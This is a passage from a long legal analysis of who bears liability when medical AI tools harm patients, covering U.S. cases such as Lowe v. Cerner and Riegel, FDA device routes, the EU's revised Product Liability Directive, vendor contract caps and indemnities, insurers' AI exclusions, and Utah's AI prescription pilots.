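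Choosing "once" triggered a default start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The ordering screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display because Cerner had built it into the software. The next screen showed the correct time at the bottom of a list of 30 orders, but Booth could approve them all without scrolling down to see it. Taylor spent the night without continuous monitoring. Booth found him unresponsive at about 10:30 a.m., and he suffered brain damage that left him unable to walk or bathe by himself.

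Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. The Fourth Circuit applied Virginia negligence law, reversed by two votes to one, and sent the case back for trial. It did not debate whether software is a product. In Virginia, a plaintiff can show that a design was unreasonably dangerous by reference to government standards, industry standards or reasonable consumer expectations. Cerner's software had a federal safety certification, but a claim could still rest on the other two. Lowe's experts cited published standards for usable health records, including one under which software should help users notice and recover from mistakes. They faulted the misleading start time and the ability to approve orders without seeing them.

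The ruling is not binding precedent, and the court did not decide whether the experts' testimony would be admissible at trial. Still, it shows that a plaintiff needs a defect that a jury can easily understand, such as a screen that displays the wrong time. When a neural network misses a bleed, the patient seldom has such a visible defect to show, though she might find one in the alert, the threshold or the way the tool displays uncertainty. Even Lowe's relatively simple claim took 32,000 pages of discovery and seven experts, by the dissenting judge's count, and few lawyers will fund that for a modest injury.

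### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A patient who cannot prove that the tool was badly designed may argue that the developer should have warned her about its weaknesses. The developer will usually invoke the learned intermediary rule, under which a maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. Courts developed the rule for prescription drugs. The doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment, so the doctor is the one who can use a technical warning.

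The learned intermediary rule can defeat a patient's failure-to-warn claim in two ways. If the developer told the radiologist that its tool often misses bleeds on blurred scans, the patient loses her claim even if nobody told her. If the developer gave no adequate warning, she must still show that a proper one would have changed what the radiologist did. A radiologist who testifies that he would have relied on the tool anyway can defeat her claim. The rule does not protect the developer from a claim that the tool's design was defective.

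A warning also has to reach the people who use the software. Developers deal mainly with hospital managers and technical staff, who may not pass the manual on to radiologists. In *Lowe*, the Fourth Circuit held that Cerner's duty extended beyond the hospital that bought the software to people who would ordinarily encounter the danger, and it counted Booth as a user. The court did not rely on the learned intermediary rule, but its reasoning would make it risky for a developer to warn only the purchasing department. Cerner also had reason to know of the problem, because a doctor at another hospital had complained in 2009 that the software delayed a patient's medication until the following day. Cerner had responded by making the start time a brighter color on that hospital's screens.

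The content of a good warning about AI is less obvious. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that developers have to disclose uncertainty and known failures without making the tool useless. A doctor learns nothing from the warning "This system may make errors." If the warning gives the miss rate for older patients, she knows when to look harder, although she still cannot tell whether the system missed something on the scan in front of her.

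Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Developers have little basis for using this rule when people ask a chatbot for advice directly, because no doctor is involved. New Jersey's highest court made an exception to the rule in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to consumers, and the argument for an exception seems stronger when a company also delivers the advice directly. Developers rely instead on disclaimers that their tools are not for diagnosis or treatment. Lanphear expects plaintiffs to answer that a product encourages that use if it takes in medical records and tells people whether to seek care. She also doubts that developers will get much help from Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, because the model produces the advice itself.

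### Federal preemption and how a device reached the market

Preemption can end a suit no matter how badly the software performed. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Supreme Court treats state negligence and product liability rules as such requirements. A developer's protection therefore depends on what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required of its device.

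*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. According to the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, this review takes an average of 1,200 hours, and the maker then needs permission to make changes that affect safety. The Court held that the approval barred the Riegels' claims about the catheter's safety. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees only the person a design injured, while the FDA also weighs the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress meant to leave injured people with no remedy.

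Makers have much less protection when the FDA clears a device because it is similar to an older one, a route called 510(k) after a section of the statute. *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) involved a pacemaker wire cleared this way. The wire apparently failed, and Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery. A 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, and the FDA had told Medtronic not to present the result as official approval. The U.S. Supreme Court let the design claim proceed because the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". It also held that states may award damages for breaking a duty that matches a federal one. A patient injured by a fully approved device may therefore still have a claim if the maker violated FDA requirements.

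Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by June 2024, four of them with premarket approval. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a later count, in which 1,376 of 1,430 devices had used 510(k) by the end of 2025. The table uses the earlier figures because they show the other routes separately.

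| Route to market | What the FDA reviews | AI devices by June 2024 | Effect on a design claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 4 | Barred, unless it matches a federal requirement that the maker broke |
| 510(k) | Similarity to a device already on sale | 924 | Usually allowed |
| De Novo | A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device | 22 | Less settled, because the FDA may attach specific controls |
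| Not a medical device | No premarket review | Not counted | No bar under the device statute |

A patient's right to sue can depend on whether the FDA approved an AI tool or only cleared it under 510(k), though news reports often describe cleared tools as "approved." Preemption currently shields very few AI developers. That could change if the FDA requires premarket approval for high-risk autonomous systems, because their developers would then be protected from many state claims.

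Patients who keep the right to sue may still lack evidence. Of 717 radiology devices with documentation in the June 2024 count, only 33 had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the test first and then follow new cases. Only 56 had been tested with a human working with the software. A patient's lawyer may therefore find no study of how the tool performs when radiologists use it. The lawyer can argue that the missing study shows carelessness, but its absence doesn't prove that a better tool would have caught the bleed.

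Much health software is not legally a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative software, electronic patient records, general wellness apps and some software that advises clinicians as falling outside the definition. Advisory software is excluded only if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The device statute's preemption clause does not cover these products, so their developers cannot use *Riegel* as a defense. But patients who sue them also have no FDA review file to examine and no device rules to cite.

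Under the exemption for advisory software, developers may avoid FDA review by letting doctors check the software's reasoning. This also lets developers argue that the doctor is responsible for the result. They give up any prospect of preemption, but most of them would not have had it anyway. Some plaintiffs will argue that a developer avoided FDA review that it should have sought. Lanphear thinks this argument could impress a jury, but patients cannot sue to enforce the device statute themselves.

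As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A chatbot developer facing a claim over medical advice therefore had no premarket approval to cite as a defense.

### When a clinician made the final decision

The developer's last argument is that a clinician, not the software, caused the harm. If a tool misses a bleed and the radiologist accepts its result, the patient must show that the radiologist would probably have found the bleed with a better tool. In some hospitals a radiologist may note an opinion before seeing the AI's result, and a change from "possible bleed" to "normal" afterward is strong evidence that the software influenced the radiologist. If the radiologist had already written "normal", the developer can argue that the tool's mistake did not affect the reading.

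A clinician's carelessness does not automatically free the developer from liability. The trial judge in *Lowe* had faulted Lowe's experts for not ruling out the hospital, the surgeon and the nurses as causes. The Fourth Circuit held that this misstated Virginia law, under which an injury can have several legal causes. Lowe needed evidence that Cerner's design was one of them. Cerner could escape liability on the ground that someone else's later negligence had replaced its own as the cause, but only if it proved that its conduct had not contributed to the injury "in the slightest degree". A mistake that the software prompted would not meet that test.

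Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented. He wrote that hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and that on the day in question they had ignored the anesthesiologist's separate order for monitoring and missed a check of Taylor's vital signs. He doubted that they would have obeyed a correct order from Booth. This is a serious factual objection, but it is the kind of dispute that juries settle. Wilkinson also thought that Lowe had sued Cerner only because it had a "deep pocket", after she had settled with the hospital within the limits of Virginia's malpractice law. If he was right, limits on what doctors and hospitals pay may lead badly injured patients to sue developers.

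A developer can also argue that it was not responsible for making the medical decision. That argument partly succeeded in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision. Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014. In August 2015 Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that offered up to 31 heart and general health tests under a license from HeartWise. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise staff entered them into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal. The measurements from his heart ultrasound came back as normal. HeartWise apparently never received the images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill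 of health. He collapsed and died that October from an inherited heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them before trial, and the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment:

| Claim | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence against HeartWise | Dismissal stands | The errors alleged were in diagnosis and care, which belonged to the clinic |
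| Fraud against HeartWise | Revived | There was evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence against the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud against the clinic | Dismissal stands | No evidence showed that its sign and brochures had changed what he did |

The license left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return a report. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's rules. But the widow had not alleged either kind of mistake, and her experts offered no evidence of them. Her cardiology expert said the program suited people in their 50s and blamed the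 clinic for using it on a 29-year-old man. Her lawyers argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but they had not alleged this in the complaint. The court added that Alabama's malpractice statute governs claims about medical care, and both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

The license therefore defined which tasks belonged to HeartWise but did not give it immunity, and the widow had sued over tasks that belonged to the clinic. A patient who pleads and proves that a developer's model was inaccurate should be able to distinguish the case. The court revived the claims against the doctors for a procedural reason and did not decide how much checking they owed, although the Stanford HAI brief says that the claims survived on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software. The fraud claim shows that a developer's advertising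 can work against its contract. HeartWise told the court that it offered only screening, but its brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union has removed or reduced most of these obstacles by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so lawyers in Europe may also dispute whether a chatbot's answers count as information or as part of a product. It also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

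If a tool covered by the directive misses a bleed in a patient in Munich, and she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

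The court also presumes a causal link where a product is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume what she could not prove. Developers can rebut all these presumptions. A radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the radiologist or the hospital.

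The directive also covers software that changes after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend a claim by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defense if the defect comes from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A system that is substantially modified, including through its own continued learning, counts as a new product from the date of the change. A tool that a hospital bought in 2025 could therefore come under the directive after a major update in 2027. A hospital that substantially modifies a system outside the developer's control can become liable as the manufacturer.

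Developers can still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defense. Lanphear notes that they cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the patient. The directive also drops an option that let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective items.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put these rules into national law. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, a patient there would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows. Products already on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

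The revised directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and does not change the negligence rules for doctors and hospitals. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A patient who blames a hospital for using an AI tool carelessly must therefore rely on national law, such as Germany's presumption about risks that a provider can fully control.

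## How contracts and insurance move the cost of AI errors

A court decides what a hospital and a developer owe an injured patient, but the two firms have often agreed beforehand how to divide the cost, and each may have an insurer that pays its share. The firm whose mistake caused the injury can therefore pay nothing.

### What developers put in their terms

Developers commonly deny that their products are for medical decisions, even when they sell them to doctors. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that the company does not intend customers to diagnose or treat health conditions with its services. Under the same terms, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for health care organizations, must always verify the information. They must not rely mainly on the output when deciding about a patient, or use it to analyze medical images or signals such as ECG traces. The ban on analyzing images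 and signals closely follows the federal exemption for advisory software, which does not cover programs that analyze them. The ban probably helps OpenAI avoid FDA review as well as lawsuits.

Doximity, a professional network for American clinicians, offers them AI tools on similar terms. Under Doximity's *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to use these tools "as clinical decision support tools" or to diagnose or treat any condition. A doctor who uses one to check a drug dose before prescribing has arguably broken the agreement.

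Other clauses make the clinician responsible for the decision. OpenEvidence's AI tool answers clinicians' medical questions, and its *Network Terms of Use* (2025) make the user "solely responsible for evaluating the information obtained from the Services". EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*, which also cover its Dyna AI tool, make users "responsible for all decisions made". A court would usually treat the decision as the treating doctor's responsibility anyway, so these clauses mainly strengthen an argument the developer could already make.

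Liability caps limit what the developer pays if that argument fails. OpenEvidence's terms capped its total liability for all claims at $100 and disclaimed liability for injury and death. OpenEvidence's *API Terms of Service* (2024) set the same $100 limit for businesses that build on the product. Doximity's limit is the greater of $100 or the user's last 12 months of fees. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records a similar limit for ordinary users of OpenAI. Large hospitals often negotiate their own agreements, so published terms are best read as a developer's opening position in those negotiations.

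An indemnity clause can require either party to cover the other's losses. OpenEvidence's users agreed to cover the company's losses and legal fees from any claim "resulting from, or alleged to result from" their use of the product. Wolters Kluwer's *Developer Portal and Content Browser License Agreement* requires organizations that build on UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, to cover claims related to their own products. A doctor who signs up for an AI tool on her phone may take on such a duty personally, and malpractice policies commonly exclude liability assumed only by contract.

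OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against claims that its output infringes someone's intellectual property, but its service terms contain no equivalent promise about output that injures a patient. Hospitals can ask for one, but *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that AI vendors may resist broad indemnities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's liability framework targets developers' indemnity clauses.

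Some contract terms could make errors harder to find. Doximity forbids users to probe its services for vulnerabilities or to monitor their performance for competitive purposes. OpenEvidence's API terms forbid attempts to discover how its algorithms work. These clauses seem aimed at hackers and rivals, and they don't stop a doctor from reporting a wrong answer. But a cautious hospital lawyer might still advise against stress-testing the products.

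Makers of electronic health records used "gag clauses" that kept hospitals from sharing screenshots and other evidence of dangerous flaws. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 largely bars such clauses for developers of federally certified health software, but many AI tools are not certified. Shared complaints can matter a great deal, as the earlier complaint about Cerner's software did in *Lowe*.

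### Who pays a $1 million judgment

Suppose an AI tool misses a broken neck, a hospital's doctor accepts the result, and the patient wins $1 million. The jury puts 70 percent of the blame on the developer and 30 percent on the hospital. State law lets the patient collect the full amount from either, and she collects it from the hospital. The hospital pays $100,000 a year for the tool, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees.

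The table shows what each firm has paid once they have settled up, depending on the terms of their contract.

| Contract between the two firms | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no indemnity | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Cap only | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Cap, and the hospital indemnifies the developer | $0 | $1 million |
| Developer indemnifies the hospital, within the cap | $100,000 | $900,000 |
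| Developer indemnifies the hospital, outside the cap | $1 million | $0 |

With no cap or indemnity, the hospital can make the developer contribute its $700,000 share. The cap cuts that to $100,000. If the hospital has also indemnified the developer, it has promised to bear that $100,000 itself, so the developer pays nothing even though it was mostly to blame.

An indemnity from the developer is worth little to the hospital if the contract's liability cap applies to it. ConductAtlas records that OpenAI's business agreement exempts indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct from its cap. But the exemption covers both parties' indemnities, so a customer that indemnifies OpenAI also has uncapped liability under that indemnity.

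These clauses do not bind the patient, because she did not agree to them. She can demand the full $1 million from the developer despite the $100,000 cap. The developer would then recover $300,000 from the hospital, or the whole $1 million if the hospital had indemnified it. If the hospital goes bankrupt, the developer's indemnity is nearly worthless, but the patient keeps her judgment against the developer.

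She receives $1 million in every row of the table, as long as somebody can pay. The clauses matter much more for deterrence. A full indemnity weakens it unless hospitals demand a lower price or buy elsewhere. Courts in many states enforce an indemnity for a firm's own negligence only if the contract explicitly covers it, and many will not let a cap limit a firm's liability for gross negligence.

A contract can still hurt the legal case of a patient who never signed it by defining each firm's job, as the license did in *HeartWise*. People who ask a chatbot for medical advice have usually accepted its terms themselves, including the cap on damages. American sales law presumes that limits on damages for personal injury from consumer goods are unfair, but courts disagree about whether software counts as goods.

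### The dispute over AI agents

An AI agent can carry out tasks, such as ordering a test or moving an appointment, without a clinician approving each step. At a *Newsweek* conference in October 2026, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described a "standoff" over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". According to Tanner, Anderson thinks providers are liable in most states when an AI tool harms a patient, but that responsibility becomes less clear when an agent acts more independently and clinicians may not know why it acted. Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

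Under OpenAI's terms, customers choose an agent's access, authority and instructions, must supervise it, and are "responsible for actions they take" through it. A reasonable argument for this is that if an agent cancels a follow-up scan, the hospital had already decided to let it do so without asking a nurse.

But the hospital did not train the model, and may not know that an update has changed the agent's behavior. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance because flaws in opaque systems are hard to spot, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A sensible contract would make the hospital pay for harm caused by permissions it should not have granted, and the developer pay for harm caused by the agent's bad behavior within reasonable permissions.

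The Stanford HAI brief recommended a similar split in 2024, with developers paying for errors in a model's output and hospitals for misuse or poor deployment. It also suggested that contracts require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance and disclose how they validated the model. The brief was optimistic that hospitals could get such terms because many developers were competing for their business. That may still hold for scan-reading software, but only a few companies make the most capable general-purpose models. Small medical practices have even less bargaining power, and Physicians Practice (2026) reports that many sign contracts without knowing what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to an error.

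Anderson did not name the parties to the standoff, and their draft contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many deals it has held up. He saw one hint of a compromise in the malpractice insurance bought by Doctronic, a company testing AI prescription renewals in Utah. AI Standard of Care's *Insurance coverage* reports that Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, accepts liability for faulty diagnoses in its contracts and insures the risk. The same site's case tracker proved unreliable, but the arrangement makes commercial sense because a clinic without an eye specialist would be reluctant to buy a diagnosis if nobody accepted liability for it.

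Contract terms may also affect whether clinicians trust a developer. *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an essay on KevinMD, a site for doctors, argues that clinicians' trust "disappears" when they see that the terms put the risk of the model's mistakes on their license. It predicts that companies offering real indemnities will win. The prediction is plausible, but the essay gives no sales figures to support it, and plenty of clinicians accept terms without reading them.

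### What insurers cover

A clinician's malpractice policy covers professional mistakes. General liability insurance covers a business when it injures people in other ways, including through products it sells, and "errors and omissions" insurance covers a software company whose work fails its customers. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report in which the insurer Beazley warns that a single injury involving AI could lead to claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies. In Beazley's survey of 600 executives, the share of digital health firms buying one combined policy rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2026. Beazley sells such insurance, so it has an interest in the warning.

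Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because nothing excluded them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it. Insurers worry mainly that one flaw can produce thousands of claims, a risk they have little history to help them price. For example, a faulty update to a scan-reading tool could cause the same mistake in 300 hospitals before anyone notices, whereas a tired radiologist might misread a few scans on one night shift.

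In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for general liability insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes harms such as defamation). Another removes cover only for the last of these. The third, for product claims, may be the most dangerous for AI developers. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for any bodily injury "arising out of" generative AI.

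The definition covers any trained model that can "create content or responses". A chatbot that gives medical advice plainly fits. A program that only marks a possible bleed on a scan is a harder case, since an insurer could call the mark a response and the developer could argue that the program generates nothing. If the insurer wins, the patient's claim stays the same size, but a young company may have no other money to pay it. A hospital that requires its supplier to hold a $5 million policy should therefore check what the policy excludes.

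It is unclear how many insurers use the new exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), saw more insurers asking regulators for permission to use them and expected rapid adoption. But in July neither she nor someone who helped write the forms could give a number. The insurer Berkley has written a much wider "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including errors and omissions, which would remove much of the cover a software company normally relies on. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, found in September that most insurers had still not addressed AI in their policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

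Doctors seem better protected than developers. An executive of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that the insurer had "currently no exclusion for AI" and would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. The insurer has since bought a competitor and now covers more than 200,000 health care professionals and organizations. The executive added that some other insurers had begun selling special AI cover, which may treat FDA-approved tools differently from experimental ones. Her statement dates from October 2025, so a doctor would need to check the current policy.

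Some insurers see AI as a chance to sell new products. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a separate policy for businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition has added clauses that expressly confirm AI cover. Both products are aimed at businesses generally.

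Contracts also limit what insurers can recover. An insurer that pays a hospital's share of a judgment usually takes over the hospital's right to claim against the developer, but it can recover no more than the hospital could have. In the $1 million example, if the hospital signed the cap, its insurer can recover only $100,000. The hospital's future premiums may then reflect the developer's mistakes as well as its own.

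### Do clinicians take the blame for systems they do not control?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She called this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the firm behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a control room light had led the operators to think that an open valve was closed.

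Lawton, Morgan and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They were concerned that when a system gives a recommendation and leaves the clinician to approve it, the clinician becomes a "sense check" who doesn't know enough about how the system reached its answer but is still legally responsible for the decision. Giorgetti and colleagues describe much the same thing as a "liability sponge". The American Medical Association makes a related argument in an issue brief covered in Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

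But a doctor who has real power to reject an output is rightly held responsible for accepting it. She can examine the patient and ask about symptoms the software had no data on, and the patient is relying on her judgment. If the law excused her whenever she followed the software, she would have less reason to look for its mistakes. The crumple-zone argument also does not help the radiologist who dismissed a correct warning of a bleed, because he had the images, the flag and the authority to act on it.

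The disagreement therefore depends on whether doctors can really reject a tool's recommendation. A doctor needs enough time to review the case, enough information to question the result, and a hospital that won't punish her for disagreeing. How often doctors catch a tool's errors is a better test of this than how often they override it, because they should rarely override a very accurate tool. If a hospital's doctors caught 60 of 100 known errors, they were exercising judgment. Had they caught only three, their approval would have been close to a formality, and a court should focus more on the hospital's staffing and the developer's design.

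Negligence law already allows for some of this, since it requires only reasonable care in the circumstances. A doctor can win on that basis and still spend years in litigation. If her insurer settles instead, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before they let a doctor practice there. An executive of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians "bear the biggest risk" from AI. That is often untrue of the financial risk, because insurers and employers pay most awards, but neither can be named in the database entry in the doctor's place.

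## Laws and bills that assign liability for medical AI

Legislators can override the contracts that hospitals and developers sign, and many are trying to. The advisory firm Manatt Health counted more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in state legislatures in the first half of 2026 (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. There is no comprehensive federal framework, so the rules are likely to differ from state to state for some time.

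Utah is the most useful case because it has tested AI that prescribes drugs and drafted a law on who is liable for it. So far the state has been willing to suspend licensing rules for AI companies, but not patients' right to sue them.

### Utah's prescription pilots

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that set aside state rules for one company at a time. The agency that regulates the activity must also sign. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

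Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025 to let its AI renew prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label, and the system checks a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent lab tests, and passes complicated cases to a physician.

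In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. Physicians check both systems closely at first and less closely later.

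| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy gets it | Two physicians approve every prescription before the pharmacy gets it |
| 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterward | Physicians review prescriptions afterward, every week |
| 3 | Physicians review 5 to 10 percent each month | Physicians review at least 10 percent each month, and every reported injury |

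Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only if, across hundreds of cases, its AI agrees with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never misses a case it should have stopped. Doctronic's first stage was originally to cover 250 patients in total. The state later required 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

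These are small numbers for catching rare mistakes. If the AI handles 250 renewals without a dangerous error, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or about one renewal in 84, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After another 1,000 clean cases, the upper limit falls to about one in 417. The first stage can expose a tool that fails often, but a tool that fails once in 200 renewals could easily pass.

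Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2 percent. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Diagnosing an urgent complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

Utah has since approved several other pilots. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The pilots added in October could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Doctronic's pilot has moved slowly. In early November 2026, just after the pilot's original term ended, Tanner reported that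 a licensed practitioner still authorized every request.

### What Utah waived and what it kept

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients a medical record. For clinicians whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, the division promised not to enforce rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct. That promise is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's assurance that licensing standards for the clinicians in its pilots are "untouched".

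Suppose a man takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, and his kidneys have begun to fail, which means the drug can raise his potassium to a dangerous level. He tells the AI that his last blood test was fine, the AI renews the drug for 90 days, and he suffers a cardiac arrest that leaves him disabled. In the first stage, he can sue the physician who approved the renewal. In the third, probably nobody has reviewed the renewal, but the prescription still carries a physician's name and license number. That physician is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, although the state has promised not to discipline her.

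The man keeps his full right to sue Doctronic because the agreement states that it does not waive or modify the remedies of anyone harmed by the company's AI. The agreement protects the state by requiring Doctronic to cover losses that the pilot causes the office and the licensing division.

Whether he collects depends on Doctronic's ability to pay. Before a company enrolls a patient, the office requires it to self-insure or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-initiated risks, because many ordinary policies don't mention AI or have begun to exclude it. The main terms of Doctronic's October 2025 agreement require adequate "financial resources" but do not mention insurance, so the state may have added the insurance requirement later. Doctronic bought a malpractice policy.

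Self-insurance is much weaker protection because claims from one bad update can use up the money a company has set aside. The office's published answers give no minimum amount for that reserve.

The office also forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their user terms. A $100 cap like the one in OpenEvidence's terms would probably break that rule. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck that officials showed the medical board, lists changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability" among improvements to the pilot.

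### Objections from the medical board and Public Citizen

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected mainly that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement late.

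The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that the board is only advisory and should make such recommendations in public meetings. The board has since formed a working group that reviews new proposals with the office.

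Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the suspension in a May letter. It argued that the decision to renew a prescription may depend on whether lab work is overdue, the patient's condition has changed or a new drug interacts with the old one. These questions apply to the man on lisinopril. Doctronic's proposal requires the AI to ask all three, but a patient can unknowingly give a wrong answer.

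The state's reply addresses only the first stage of the pilot, although the later stages are the reason for having one. But the board seems to assume that doctors reassess patients at every renewal, and Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A fair test would compare injuries after AI renewals with injuries after ordinary ones, but the pilot's benchmarks mostly measure how often the AI and a physician agree.

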